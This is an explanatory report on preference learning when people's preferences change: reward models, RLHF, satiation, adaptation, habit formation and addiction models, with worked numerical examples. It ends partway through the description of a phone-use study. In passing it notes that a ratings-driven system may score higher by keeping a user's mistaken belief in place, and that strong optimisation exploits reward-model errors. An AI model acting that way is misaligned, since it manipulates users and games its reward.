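# Preference Learning When Satisfying Desires Changes Them

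## What preference learning assumes about people

Preference learning is the branch of machine learning that infers what people want from their choices and judgments. Shops, video platforms and music services use it to decide what to show a customer next, and AI companies use it to train chatbots to give answers people approve of. It is useful when nobody can write the goal down. There is no formula for a helpful reply or a good song, but most people can tell which of two songs they would rather hear.

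The usual methods treat a person's wants as fixed, to be measured and then served. But satisfying a want often changes it. A meal ends the hunger for it, one cigarette makes the next more likely, and a long-awaited promotion soon becomes the starting point for hopes of another. Economists call preferences endogenous when the process that serves them also shapes them. AI alignment is the field that tries to make AI systems act as people want. Kanwal and Tran (2026) find in *Constructive Alignment* that most approaches in this field still treat preferences as fixed targets, despite a large body of contrary evidence from psychology and economics.

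### From choices to scores

Preference learning draws on several kinds of evidence about what people want. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on training language models, describes companies that ask people to compare two outputs, score one from 1 to 5, or press a thumbs-up or thumbs-down button. Companies can also use behaviour that wasn't meant as feedback, such as how long a page stayed open or whether the user asked the same question again. Of these, developers usually use comparisons to train language models. Even when raters use an eight-point scale to mark how much better one answer is, developers commonly keep only which answer the rater preferred.

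To turn comparisons into scores, most developers use a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It gives each option a number r, its reward, and makes the chance of preferring A to B depend on the difference between the two rewards:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

This is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that runs from 0 to 1. Suppose that, for some user of a recipe app, lentil soup has a reward of 2 and an omelette has a reward of 1. The difference is 1, exp(−1) is about 0.37, and 1/1.37 is about 0.73, so the formula predicts that the user will pick the soup 73 times in 100. With equal rewards the prediction is 50 in 100, and with a difference of 3 it is 95. Adding ten to both rewards doesn't change the prediction, so the scores have no natural zero, and ranking the soup above the omelette doesn't show whether the user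 enjoys either.

Preference learning estimates the difference between two options' scores from the choices people make. If the user picked the soup 73 times in 100, the difference that makes this record most probable is about 1. To cover millions of possible outputs, developers train a reward model, a function that predicts how a person would rate an output. They adjust it to minimise a penalty, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the option the person chose. With a difference of 1, the penalty is 0.31 each time the user picks the soup and 1.31 each time the user picks the omelette.

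The rewards in the formula do not change over time, so when the same person chooses differently on two occasions, the model treats the difference as noise. Suppose that the user chooses the soup 88 times in 100 in January and the omelette 88 times in 100 in June. The pooled choices are evenly split, so the fitted difference in reward is zero. The app therefore models the user as indifferent, although they had a clear preference in both months. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on the theory of deep learning, accordingly treats the Bradley–Terry model as a local approximation to a complex feedback process, and adds that a system trained on comparisons can change which comparisons people make later.

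### Reward models and decision processes

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses the reward model to train a language model, in a process Lambert describes in three steps. Developers first train the language model to follow instructions, then collect human comparisons of its answers and fit a reward model to them. Finally, the language model produces new answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely. For InstructGPT, OpenAI's forerunner of ChatGPT, the first step used roughly 10,000 examples, the second used comparisons on 33,000 prompts, and the third used another 31,000 prompts. Developers usually add a penalty for straying far from the starting model, because the reward model only approximates human judgement and optimising strongly for its scores will exploit its errors.

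That last step uses a fixed reward function. The reward model's score depends only on the prompt and the answer, so it would be the same for a reader who had seen a hundred similar answers that week. The set-up also leaves out any effect of the answer on the reader. In its standard form, each prompt and its answer are a complete episode, and the answer does not affect which prompt comes next. Developers can extend this to treat a whole conversation as one episode.

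Reinforcement learning took its concept of reward from control engineering, where the goal is fixed. Its standard model, the Markov decision process, consists of the states the world can be in, the actions the system can take, the transitions (the chances of moving from one state to another after each action), and the rewards. The system looks for a policy, a rule for choosing actions, that collects the most reward over a number of steps called the horizon. In Lambert's example of a thermostat, the state is the room's temperature, the actions are heater on and heater off, and the transitions are the physics of heating and cooling. The reward is 1 whenever the room is within two degrees of 70°F and 0 otherwise, and this rule stays the same however the temperature changes. If someone gets used to warm rooms over the winter and finds 70°F chilly by February, the model can represent that change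 only as an error in its reward.

Lambert sees the same mismatch in RLHF, where the mathematics requires a fixed return for a given state and action, but human preferences drift with experience. This drift may begin with the paid raters, whose standards can shift as they work through a long series of examples. The fitting procedure nonetheless treats each label as independent.

### How one preference state leads to the next

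A model of a changing person needs one more ingredient, a rule for the change. Let θₜ stand for the person's preference state at time t, meaning everything in the person that fixes how they would rate an outcome at that moment, and let xₜ stand for what the person has just received. Then

θₜ₊₁ = f(θₜ, xₜ)

The function f describes the person's preference dynamics. Fixed preferences are the special case in which f returns θₜ unchanged whatever the person receives. *Towards Psychologically-Grounded Dynamic Preference Models* (Curmei, Haupt and colleagues, 2022) gives a more general version for recommender systems, in which the change can depend on the person's whole history and on chance. Apart from chance, f is just as general if θ includes whatever part of the history still affects how preferences change, such as the number of slices of cake the person has already eaten this evening.

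Satiation is a short-lived fall in enjoyment after repeated consumption. The third slice of cake pleases less than the first, but next week the first slice is good again. Redden (2015), in *Desire over Time*, reports that people who ate the same macaroni and cheese once a week for five weeks showed no satiation, apparently because seven days were enough to recover. Here f goes down with each helping and back up with each pause. Redden compares a person's desire at any one time to a snapshot from a film that is still running.

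In hedonic adaptation, the feeling that came with a lasting change in circumstances fades, even without repeated consumption. *Hedonic adaptation* (Frederick and Loewenstein, 1999) describes this for both favourable and unfavourable circumstances. In a study that Curmei and colleagues cite, students chose a sticker and put it on something they used daily. Over three days, their reported happiness with the sticker fell by 4.5 points on a 100-point scale.

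In other cases f works in the opposite direction. In habit formation, consuming more of something now raises demand for it later, as when an office worker who began with a cup of coffee on Mondays comes to need one every morning. Mere exposure can also make people like something more. In 1968 a lecturer at Oregon State University let a student attend a course fully covered by a black bag, and the other students were hostile at first but later became friendly. In an experiment closer to online media, people rated the look of invented products on a seven-point scale, and each additional showing raised the rating by about 0.2 points.

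Curmei and colleagues model exposure by moving the person's taste a fixed fraction of the way towards whatever the system shows. Suppose sports videos sit at 1 on a scale, a viewer who dislikes sport starts at −1, and the fraction is a tenth. The viewer's taste is at −0.8 after one video, −0.62 after two, and just above zero after seven, so the viewer now mildly likes sport. The numbers are invented and the real fraction is unknown, but the example shows how small steps in one direction can reverse a preference that a system has already measured.

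A person's aspiration level, the standard against which they judge what they have, can rise as their results improve. A runner who was delighted to finish ten kilometres in just under an hour is disappointed with 58 minutes a year later. She rates the faster time lower because her aspiration level has risen.

Under these forms of f, the same evidence can justify opposite responses. If a listener skips a song, satiation would be a reason to stop playing it for a month, while the exposure model would be a reason to play it more. A log of skips does not show which model applies.

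*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) argues that counting θ as part of the state, alongside the room temperature, does not settle which of a person's opinions the system should follow when those opinions change. For example, a viewer who disliked sport before watching the videos and likes it afterwards has a different opinion at each time about being shown them. Instead of keeping the ordinary decision process and enlarging its state, the paper gives the process a separate reward function for each condition a person may be in.

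### Changes that look alike in the data

Suppose a man orders green curry every Friday for three months and then stops. He may have tired of it and would now enjoy it less. He may have tried the noodle soup and found that he would have preferred it all along, in which case his belief about what he enjoys has changed but his taste hasn't. Or the restaurant may have raised the price. His order history is the same in all three cases, so telling them apart takes more evidence. His rating of the curry as he eats it would fall only if he had tired of it, and a return to the old price would bring him back only if the price had driven him away.

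People are often wrong about how much they will enjoy something. In a study that Redden describes, people who were about to eat an unfamiliar yogurt every day for a week expected to like it less as the days went by, but they came to like it more. In another, people tired of a massage more slowly when it included breaks, but when asked beforehand, they chose to have none. A system that learned from that choice would have learned people's inaccurate forecast of their own enjoyment.

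Current methods do not separate these components. Carroll and colleagues point out that techniques that infer rewards from behaviour also pick up beliefs, moods and mistakes, so a weak chess player can look like someone trying to lose. They therefore let θ cover a person's whole cognitive state. The preference state defined above is equally broad and includes beliefs and appetite, while prices and menus belong to the state of the world. Carroll and colleagues consider it debatable whether a person who refuses a second breakfast right after the first has changed preferences, and they leave the question open.

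The distinction still affects what a system should do. A mistaken belief calls for information, but a system rewarded for good ratings may score higher by leaving the mistake in place or adding to it. Better data collection can't always make the distinction, because people partly form their preferences as they make choices and answer questions. Kanwal and Tran review experiments in which people valued an option more after choosing it. The effect was most frequent when their preferences had been weak or uncertain beforehand, and later researchers explain part of it as learning and inference. The wording of a question also has an effect, and people view a medical treatment more favorably when they hear its survival rate than when they hear the matching death rate.

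### Wanting and liking

Even a perfect record of a person's choices would leave out part of their preference state. Psychologists distinguish liking, the pleasure or satisfaction of having something, from wanting, the drive to seek or continue it. The two generally rise and fall together, according to *Predicting Behavior With Implicit Measures*, but they rely on different brain processes, and one can change without the other.

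*The Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction 30 Years On* (Robinson and Berridge, 2024) describes how experimenters separated wanting from liking. Rats lick their lips at sweet tastes and gape at bitter ones, much as human infants do, so researchers can measure liking without relying on what the animal chooses. Researchers destroyed 98 to 99 per cent of the dopamine, a chemical messenger, in the reward areas of rats' brains. The rats no longer ate or drank voluntarily, but they still reacted with normal pleasure when sugar solution ran into their mouths. When researchers stimulated the dopamine system instead, rats pursued and ate more food without showing more enjoyment. People with Parkinson's disease, which depletes dopamine, also gave milkshakes normal ratings even when they were apathetic about getting one.

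"Wanting" here has a narrower meaning than in everyday use. *The neurophysiological Behavioral Perspective Model of consumer choice* distinguishes ordinary desire, which has a goal that a person can state, from craving, which is triggered by cues. A smoker can want to quit, in the ordinary sense, and still crave a cigarette on seeing an open packet.

For the update rule, this means that θ has at least two parts, wanting and liking, and the same experience can change them in different directions. Robinson and Berridge argue that when vulnerable people use drugs repeatedly, their wanting grows while their liking stays level or declines. Clicks, purchases and return visits record what a person went after, which is closer to wanting. A rating given afterwards is closer to liking, though memory and the wording of the question affect it.

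In one experiment that Robinson and Berridge describe, cocaine users could press one button for a very small dose of the drug or another for salt water. The dose was too low for the users to report feeling anything or for the researchers to detect any effect on the heart. The users said that both buttons were worthless and often insisted that they had tried the two equally, but they had pressed the cocaine button more.

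## Hedonic adaptation and satiation: how satisfaction fades

Satiation and hedonic adaptation both make people enjoy a thing less even though it is as good as ever. A listener who tires of a song by its tenth play in a day is satiated, while a tenant who stops noticing the sea view from a new flat by the second winter has adapted to it.

Taking away the source of satisfaction helps to distinguish satiation from hedonic adaptation. If a listener tires of a song and then doesn't hear it for a month, they like it about as much as they did at the start. A tenant who gets used to a sea view and then has to move back to their old flat is worse off than at the start, because the flat that once seemed good now seems dark. The boundary isn't sharp, since a few years in the old flat would probably make a sea view exciting again.

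### How the neutral point moves

Luhmann and Intelisano (2018), in *Hedonic Adaptation and the Set Point for Subjective Well-Being*, set out a pair of equations that Frederick and Loewenstein proposed for adaptation:

ALₜ = a·Xₜ₋₁ + (1 − a)·ALₜ₋₁

uₜ = c + f(Xₜ − ALₜ)

X is the quality of what the person has, and AL is the adaptation level, the quality that currently feels neutral. The number a, between 0 and 1, sets how fast AL adjusts to experience. Enjoyment u is an S-shaped function f of the gap between X and AL, steep near the neutral point and flat far from it.

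Suppose the old flat rates 5, the new one rates 7, and a is 0.5. In the first month, the new flat is 2 points above the adaptation level. The level rises to 6 in the second month and 6.5 in the third, so the gap shrinks to 1 and then 0.5. If the tenant moves back in the fourth month, the level has reached 6.75 and the old flat is 1.75 below it. The constant c stands for whatever is good or bad regardless of experience. For example, a new romantic relationship may feel good however many came before it. When c is above zero, some enjoyment remains however long the person has had the thing, so the equations allow for incomplete adaptation.

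Enjoyment can also fade because f itself flattens, which Frederick and Loewenstein call desensitisation. The two mechanisms look alike until the tenant leaves. A tenant whose neutral point has risen will then mind losing the view more than one who has become less sensitive to differences between flats. Some psychologists use the word adaptation only for the rise in the neutral point. A person's aspiration level depends partly on the adaptation level, but it can also rise because of what other people have.

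### Lottery winners and accident victims

In 1971 the psychologists Philip Brickman and Donald Campbell argued that what feels neutral to people always adjusts to what they have, so lasting happiness would take an endless supply of new pleasures. They called this the hedonic treadmill. Seven years later, in the study people most often cite for the idea, Brickman, Dan Coates and Ronnie Janoff-Bulman asked three groups to rate their present happiness from 0 to 5. The 22 lottery winners averaged 4.00, the 29 people paralysed in accidents averaged 2.96, and the 22 people in the comparison group averaged 3.82.

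The popular retelling, in which neither event made any difference, doesn't match the original figures. Replication Index's *Life-Events, Adaptation, and SWB* (2026), a textbook chapter by the psychologist Ulrich Schimmack, traces one version to an influential 1984 review, which stated that quadriplegics were no less happy than other people. In fact, the accident victims scored 0.86 points below the comparison group, about three quarters of a standard deviation, which Luhmann and Intelisano call quite strong. Brickman and his co-authors were surprised that the victims' average was still above the middle of the scale.

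The lottery result is also weaker than the retelling suggests. The winners scored slightly higher, and a comparison between groups of 22 would usually fail to detect a true difference of, say, a third of a standard deviation. The study also measured everyone only once, after the event. Clark, Diener and colleagues (2008) point out in *Lags and Leads in Life Satisfaction* that outgoing people may be both happier and more likely to take up the activities that cause spinal injuries. If so, the accident victims lost more happiness than the comparison suggests.

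Erik Lindqvist, Robert Östling and David Cesarini later studied the long-run effects of lottery wealth in Sweden, asking separately about happiness and life satisfaction, as well as mental health and satisfaction with finances, friends, home and other parts of life. According to *A large lottery win makes us more content with life*, a summary from the Swedish Institute for Social Research, a large win leaves people more satisfied with their lives but not necessarily happier. A winner might feel much as before day to day and still judge that life has gone better. Evidence of adaptation to money therefore depends partly on whether researchers ask about happiness or life satisfaction.

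### Which events people adapt to

Better evidence comes from panel studies, which question the same people year after year, before and after an event. They show that people adapt to some events much more than to others. Luhmann and Intelisano conclude that people on average adapt within a few years to marriage, childbirth and divorce, and more slowly to the death of a partner, while unemployment and disability bring more permanent changes. *Subjective well-being and adaptation to life events* (Luhmann, Hofmann and colleagues, 2012) provides part of the evidence, combining 188 publications covering 65,911 people. Individuals also differ a good deal. Over several years, most people's life satisfaction stays roughly level, but for about one person in five it rises or falls lastingly.

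Clark and colleagues tested whether people adapt to six life events, using twenty years of a German panel that asks people every year to rate their satisfaction with life from 0 to 10. The data included over 130,000 answers from people aged 16 to 60. For each event, the researchers estimated the effect on satisfaction in the first year, the second year and so on, up to five years or more. The later effects would be zero if people adapted completely, and about as large as the first if they didn't adapt at all. The data were consistent with complete adaptation to marriage, divorce, widowhood, the birth of a child and being laid off, but showed little sign of adaptation to unemployment.

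A result consistent with complete adaptation does not establish it, especially in a small sample, and the panel included only 123 men who lost a spouse. Richard Lucas, who co-wrote the paper, had reached a different conclusion a year earlier in *Adaptation and the Set-Point Model of Subjective Well-Being*, which lists divorce and the death of a spouse among the events with lasting effects. In another analysis of the same German panel, Lucas found only partial adaptation to divorce. Conclusions about adaptation to these two events therefore depend partly on the statistical method.

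The measured effect of marriage on happiness depends heavily on the starting point. Many German couples live together for years before the wedding, so comparing married life with the year before it misses most of the change. Replication Index describes a study in which single people became happier when they moved in with a partner, became happier still around the wedding, and then returned to their level from living together, which was still higher than when they were single. In Schimmack's analysis of the panel, life satisfaction averaged 7.27 for people who had a partner throughout an eight-year period, 7.31 for those who found one only towards the end, and 6.70 for those who had no partner throughout. If the benefit of a partner wore off, the long-standing couples should have scored well below the new ones.

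Age can mislead in a similar way. Luhmann and Intelisano describe a study that followed people who married and similar people who stayed single. The married people returned to their earlier level of satisfaction, but the single people fell below theirs over the same years. A before-and-after comparison of the married people alone would have shown complete adaptation, even though marriage had kept them more satisfied than they would otherwise have been.

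Unemployment is the clearest case against automatic adaptation. Replication Index reports that satisfaction stays low during unemployment and recovers with a new job, but doesn't rise above that of people who never lost one. It also reports that income accounts for much of the effect. If people's neutral point fell while they were out of work, their satisfaction would recover before they found a job, and the new job would then lift it above that of people who had stayed employed. A researcher interviewed for PsyPost's *Happiness and life events* describes the effect in a newer German analysis as relatively small and transient, and larger in the 1990s and early 2000s, when jobs were scarcer. The two accounts are compatible if people now recover sooner because they find work sooner.

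Disability covers too many conditions to say in general whether people adapt to it. Replication Index describes an analysis of German and British panels that found moderate to large drops in life satisfaction and little recovery, but many participants were older and in worsening health. Another study found that people born with a mobility disability were more satisfied than people who acquired one later, even when the second group had lived with it for decades. If people's neutral point followed their experience, the second group's should have caught up by then. The chapter's explanation is that people born with a disability form their idea of a good life around it, while the others have to revise an idea they already hold.

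In one housing experiment, people adapted by one measure of satisfaction but not by another. Researchers gave prefabricated houses to randomly selected, very poor families in El Salvador, Mexico and Uruguay who had been living in shacks made of cardboard and tin. The families became more satisfied with their housing and stayed that way. They also became more satisfied with their quality of life, but that gain disappeared within about 28 months. Schimmack suspects that people rarely think about their house when asked about life as a whole. If so, the benefit lasted, but the families' answers to the general question no longer reflected it.

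People may also change how they use a rating scale. A patient might rate a bad week 4 before a serious illness and an equally bad week 6 afterwards. *Scale Norming Undermines the Use of Life Satisfaction Scale Data* argues that studies that cannot detect this change may overstate how quickly and fully people adapt. The paper compared people's ratings with plots of their satisfaction over ten years. Of 1,127 people whose plots moved by more than one point in total, only 147 ended close enough to where they began to count as possible cases of adaptation. Any system that learns from ratings has the same difficulty, because a rating may return to its old value only because the person now uses the scale differently.

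### Enjoyment over minutes and days

Over shorter periods, researchers can repeat an experience under controlled conditions and then stop it. Habituation is the weakening of a response to a repeated stimulus. In *Habituation of reinforcer effectiveness*, Lloyd, Medina and colleagues (2014) argue that it applies to rewards in general. They found that animals working to switch on a light slowed down within a single session, much as animals do when they work for food. Something other than fullness must cause the decline with light, since light doesn't fill the stomach.

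Offering people a different food helps to separate habituation from fullness. People who have slowed down on one food work harder again when offered a new one, although their stomachs are no emptier. A distraction can also revive the response to the original food. In one study that Lloyd and colleagues cite, people who watched television during a meal ate more.

Habituation is faster when the stimulus is more frequent or less intense, and the response recovers at least partly after a pause. Therapists who use rewards to encourage a behaviour have learned from experience to vary the rewards. After several rounds of repetition and rest, the response tends to decline sooner or further, and some of the habituation can last for weeks. Habituation did not build up in this way across the weekly servings of macaroni and cheese that Redden describes.

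Some short experiments can't distinguish satiation from adaptation. In the sticker study, nobody took the stickers away and then brought them back, so either process could explain why the students' happiness faded.

### A model of satiation and rest

A music service that accounts for satiation has to decide when to play a favourite song again. *Rebounding Bandits for Modeling Satiation Effects* (Liu, Kılınç-Karzan and colleagues, 2021) models this decision as a version of the multi-armed bandit, a standard machine learning problem in which a player repeatedly chooses one of several slot machines, or arms, and tries to collect as much as possible. Each machine's average payout stays the same in the ordinary problem, but in a rebounding bandit it drops as the machine is played and recovers while the machine is left alone.

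Each item has a satiation level s, which starts at zero and changes as follows:

sₜ = γ(sₜ₋₁ + uₜ₋₁) + noise

Here u is 1 if the system chose the item at the previous step and 0 if it didn't. The retention factor γ, which is at least 0 and below 1, is the share of satiation that carries over to the next step. The enjoyment from choosing the item at time t is

μₜ = b − λsₜ

where b is the enjoyment of a fresh item and λ sets how strongly satiation reduces it. Take a song with b = 10, γ = 0.5 and λ = 4, and ignore the noise. Played over and over, its satiation level goes 0, 0.5, 0.75, 0.875 and so on towards 1, and the listener's enjoyment goes 10, 8, 7, 6.5 and so on towards 6. Each further play costs less than the one before. When the service stops playing the song, satiation halves at every step and enjoyment climbs back towards 10, quickly at first and then more slowly.

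Now add a second song, B, which the listener likes less. It has b = 7.5 and the same γ and λ as the favourite, A. With room for three plays, the service could do the following:

| Order | First play | Second play | Third play | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, A, A | 10 | 8 | 7 | 25 |
| A, A, B | 10 | 8 | 7.5 | 25.5 |
| A, B, A | 10 | 7.5 | 9 | 26.5 |

Alternating gives more enjoyment because A recovers to 9 while B is playing. The advantage grows in the long run, when repeating A brings 6 per play and alternating averages about 7.4. Every pair of plays of the same song lowers total enjoyment by λγᵈ, where d is the number of steps between them. Three plays of A in a row contain two pairs one step apart, which lower the total by 2 each, and one pair two steps apart, which lowers it by 1. The order A, B, A contains only the pair two steps apart, for a loss of 1. But if B's fresh enjoyment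 were below 6, three plays of A would beat alternating.

The middle row of the table shows the greedy policy, which always picks whatever the listener would enjoy most at that moment. At the second step A is worth 8 and B only 7.5, so the greedy policy plays A again, even though the listener would have enjoyed A more a step later. A system has to look at least one step ahead to account for the benefit of waiting.

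Liu and colleagues prove that the greedy policy is optimal, for any number of steps, when all items have the same b, γ and λ and there is no noise in how satiation develops. The policy then cycles through the items, so the service can follow it without knowing the three numbers. The greedy policy is also optimal when γ is zero for every item, because then nobody tires of anything. Real catalogues rarely meet either condition. Liu and colleagues note that people can enjoy tacos two days running but need time to recover from a steakhouse.

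When items differ, finding the best order means comparing a number of possible sequences that grows exponentially with the length of the session. Two songs can be arranged in about a billion ways over thirty plays. Liu and colleagues therefore study a compromise in which the system plans the best next w steps, carries them out and then plans again. If w is about the square root of the total number of steps (ten for a session of a hundred), the total shortfall from the best possible order grows no faster than that square root, so the shortfall per play shrinks as sessions get longer.

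In practice, a service has neither the numbers nor a direct measure of the listener's current satiation. The algorithm that Liu and colleagues propose first chooses each item repeatedly, then estimates from the falling rewards how satiation works, and uses those estimates to plan. The drawback is that the listener has to sit through repeats in the first stage while the system learns how quickly they become tiresome.

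The model leaves out some of what the habituation experiments found. Because γ and λ are fixed, the tenth round of repetition and rest follows the same course as the first, whereas habituation tends to set in faster each time. Each item also has its own satiation level, so hearing five similar ballads in a row doesn't reduce enjoyment of a sixth. And because b is fixed, enjoyment of an item always returns toward the same value during a rest, so the model cannot represent a permanent change in a listener's taste.

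## Habit formation and addiction: how consumption creates demand

In the satiation model, each play of a song adds to a stock that fades with rest, and the stock makes the next play less enjoyable. Economists model habits with nearly the same equation, except that the stock makes people want the next unit more. Someone who has smoked heavily all month gains more from having another cigarette instead of going without than someone who has smoked only two cigarettes. A seller or recommender system has therefore created part of the demand it meets today.

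### A stock of past use

Suppose a person's daily viewing on a video app, in minutes, follows two rules:

cₜ = 10 + 0.3 Sₜ

Sₜ₊₁ = 0.5 Sₜ + cₜ

Here c is the day's viewing and S is the stock left by past viewing. Each day the stock halves, and then the day's viewing is added to it. A new user has no stock and watches for 10 minutes.

| Day | Stock | Minutes watched |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 10 |
| 2 | 10 | 13 |
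| 3 | 18 | 15.4 |
| 4 | 24.4 | 17.3 |
| 5 | 29.5 | 18.9 |
| Long run | 50 | 25 |

Viewing climbs towards 25 minutes a day, closing a fifth of the remaining gap each day. It settles there because a stock of 50 loses 25 overnight, which 25 minutes of viewing replaces. The videos are no better than on the first day, so the extra 15 minutes are due entirely to earlier viewing. If the app then breaks down for two days, the stock falls to 12.5 and the person watches for about 14 minutes on returning. A temporary interruption therefore lowers use for some time after it ends.

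The result depends on the coefficient 0.3. If k stands for this number, putting the first rule into the second gives

Sₜ₊₁ = (0.5 + k) Sₜ + 10

As long as k is below 0.5, the bracket is below 1 and the stock settles. At 0.4, viewing levels off at 50 minutes. At 0.5, the stock creates enough new demand to replace what fades, so it grows by 10 every day and viewing rises from 10 minutes to 15, 20, 25 and so on without limit. Above 0.5, the daily increases get larger. Nobody can watch for more than 24 hours a day, so in practice k has to fall at high levels of use.

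### Reinforcement, tolerance and adjacent complementarity

The example takes the demand rule as given. Becker and Murphy (1988), in *A Theory of Rational Addiction*, derive such a rule from the choices of a person who looks ahead and weighs the consequences. Their stock, which they call consumption capital, grows with consumption c and decays at a rate δ:

dS/dt = c − δS

For a harmful good such as cigarettes, a larger stock lowers the person's well-being or earnings but also raises the benefit of consuming another unit now. For a person who looks ahead, the full price is therefore the shop price plus the value of the later harm. For a beneficial habit such as jogging, the value of the later benefit is subtracted instead.

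As the stock of a harmful good grows, the benefit of the next unit rises, but so does its full price. Consumption increases only if the first effect is larger. Becker and Murphy call this adjacent complementarity, and they count a person as potentially addicted to a good exactly when it holds, meaning that consuming more now leads the person to consume more later. In the version of their model with quadratic utility, the condition is

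(σ + 2δ) α_cS > −α_SS

The term α_cS measures how much the stock adds to the benefit of another unit, and −α_SS measures how quickly the harm from each further addition to the stock grows. The person discounts the future at rate σ. Impatience and fast decay make addiction more likely because both reduce the weight of future harm. The condition depends on both the person and the good, so the same drink can be addictive for one person and not for another.

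Studies of harmful addictions usually find both reinforcement, meaning that consuming more now raises later consumption, and tolerance, meaning that a given amount satisfies less after heavier past use. In *Addiction and Present-Biased Preferences*, O'Donoghue and Rabin (2002) use a simple model to explain how people can consume more of something that satisfies them less. Each day, a person either uses the product or refrains. Past use lowers well-being either way, but more on days when the person refrains.

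Suppose a day with cigarettes is worth 10 − k to a smoker and a day without them is worth 9 − 2k, where k is the current addiction level. Someone who has never smoked has k = 0, so smoking is worth 10 and refraining 9. If three quarters of the addiction level survives each day and smoking adds 1, daily smoking takes k towards 4. Smoking is then worth 6 and refraining 1. The smoker is worse off than at the start but has a much stronger reason to smoke. The Bradley–Terry formula uses only the difference in value between options, so it would give a 73% chance of smoking at first and 99% later. A system that learned from these choices would infer a growing preference for smoking but would not detect that the value of a day with cigarettes had fallen from 10 to 6.

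### Thresholds and abrupt quitting

A steady state is a level of use that exactly replaces what decays, such as the 25 minutes in the video example. That one is stable, meaning that viewing returns to it after a disturbance. When adjacent complementarity is strong enough, the steady state becomes unstable, and a small disturbance grows.

For example, suppose the demand rule is instead 0.6S − 10, with use never below zero, and half the stock again survives each day. At a stock of 100, the person uses 50 units, which replaces exactly what fades. At 110, use is 56 and the next day's stock is 111. At 90, use is 44 and the stock falls to 89. The distance from 100 grows by a tenth each day, so if two people with nearly the same history are on opposite sides of 100, one can become a heavy user while the other stops altogether.

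Becker and Murphy expect additions to the stock of past consumption to raise current consumption less once the stock is large, so heavy use eventually levels off at a second, stable steady state. Few people should then remain light users of a highly addictive good. Becker and Murphy cite cigarettes and cocaine, whose consumption clusters near zero and at a much higher level. Alcohol consumption is spread more evenly, presumably because many drinkers are not addicted.

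A temporary event can have permanent effects if it pushes someone over the threshold. Becker and Murphy mention divorce, unemployment, peer pressure in adolescence and the stress of fighting in Vietnam. Most American veterans who became addicted to drugs there stopped after coming home, but many did not.

The same model can explain why people quit suddenly. When the link between present and future use is very strong, the best plan changes abruptly at a critical stock. A person just above it expects to use heavily tomorrow, which makes heavy use worthwhile today, while a person just below it expects to stop, so use today loses much of its value. A smoker who decides to quit should therefore do so at once, accepting severe short-term discomfort for a larger gain later. Becker and Murphy conclude that a weak will isn't needed to explain why people quit "cold turkey".

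"A Theory of Rational Addiction" explains binges with two stocks, appetite and weight. Eating increases both, but appetite fades quickly while weight comes off slowly. Appetite drives eating up until the extra weight brings eating back down, and eating rises again only after enough weight has come off.

### Can a foreseen addiction be rational?

Becker and Murphy call a person "rational" if they follow a consistent plan to get the most out of life, even if they care very little about the future. The person's underlying preferences stay fixed in this model while the stock changes. This report counts the stock as part of the preference state θ, so a person whose preferences are fixed by Becker and Murphy's definition can still have changing preferences as the report uses the term.

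Critics object that Becker and Murphy's theory portrays addicts as happy, when many are miserable. Becker and Murphy reply that people often become addicted because something has made them unhappy, and that they would be unhappier still without the drug. They compare smokers who say they want to quit but can't with single people who say they want to marry but can't. In their view, such smokers will quit once they find a method whose long-term benefits sufficiently exceed its short-term costs.

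Røgeberg (2020) explains in *Addiction Classics* that, under the theory, addictive behaviour is a subset of rational behaviour and needs no more government attention than any other consumption choice. *Taking Absurd Theories Seriously* criticises the whole family of such theories as "empirically unfalsifiable" and objects to using them to judge people's welfare.

If smokers look ahead, news of a future tax rise should reduce smoking before the tax takes effect, because a smoker who expects to smoke less later has less reason to keep up the habit now. Early studies tested this prediction and found that smoking was lower in the year before a price rise. In *Is Addiction “Rational”?* (2001), Gruber and Kőszegi pointed out that American states had passed only 8 of 160 cigarette tax changes at least a year before they took effect, so most smokers could not have known about them that early. The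 earlier result reversed when they allowed for separate trends in each state.

Gruber and Kőszegi instead examined the months between when a state passed a cigarette tax rise and when it took effect. They used birth records, which include how much each mother smoked, and found that smoking fell after the rise was announced. This is good evidence against the view that smokers ignore the future entirely, though pregnant women may respond differently from other smokers.

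Looking ahead doesn't mean that people will stick to their plans. O'Donoghue and Rabin describe present bias, in which a person gives extra weight to whatever happens now:

Uₜ = uₜ + β(δuₜ₊₁ + δ²uₜ₊₂ + …)

In this formula δ is an ordinary discount factor, and β is below 1 for someone with present bias. Suppose β is 0.5, δ is 1, and a night of drinking brings 10 units of pleasure that night and 15 units of discomfort the next day. A day before the drinking, both are in the future, so they count as 5 and 7.5, and the person prefers to stay sober. On the night itself, the pleasure counts as 10 and the discomfort still counts as 7.5, so the person drinks. The preference reverses only because the drink is closer, since the person has learned nothing new in between.

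Gruber and Kőszegi added present bias to the Becker–Murphy model and found that the modified model also predicts that smokers will respond to announced taxes. Their data could not distinguish the two versions, but the versions imply very different tax policies. In the original model, a tax should reflect only the harm that smokers do to others. With present bias, it should also reflect the harm they do to their later selves. Gruber and Kőszegi put that harm at about $30 a pack, and in their simulations even modest present bias raised the best tax by at least a dollar a pack.

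The harm also depends on whether people know about their own present bias. O'Donoghue and Rabin compare people who fully foresee it with people who do not foresee it at all. Those who foresee it may refrain today to make tomorrow's temptation easier to resist, or give in because addiction seems inevitable. Those who do not may decide every week to quit the following week. The analysis suggests that, in realistic conditions, self-control problems are a plausible cause of severely harmful addictions only when people are partly unaware of those problems. This result is theoretical and depends on how temptation changes over a person's life.

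### Paying people to use their phones less

In *Digital Addiction*, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2021) tested for habit formation and self-control problems separately. In spring 2020 they recruited about 2,000 American adults through Facebook and Instagram advertisements, and analysed the 1,933 who completed the study. Participants installed an Android app that recorded their screen time. The experiment covered Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers, which participants initially used for an average of 153 minutes a day.

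The researchers offered a randomly chosen quarter of participants a bonus of $2.50 for every hour they cut from their use over three weeks. These participants learned about the bonus three weeks before it began. In a separate random draw, 60 per cent of all participants got a tool for setting daily time limits on their apps. The researchers tracked everyone's use for six weeks after the payments ended.

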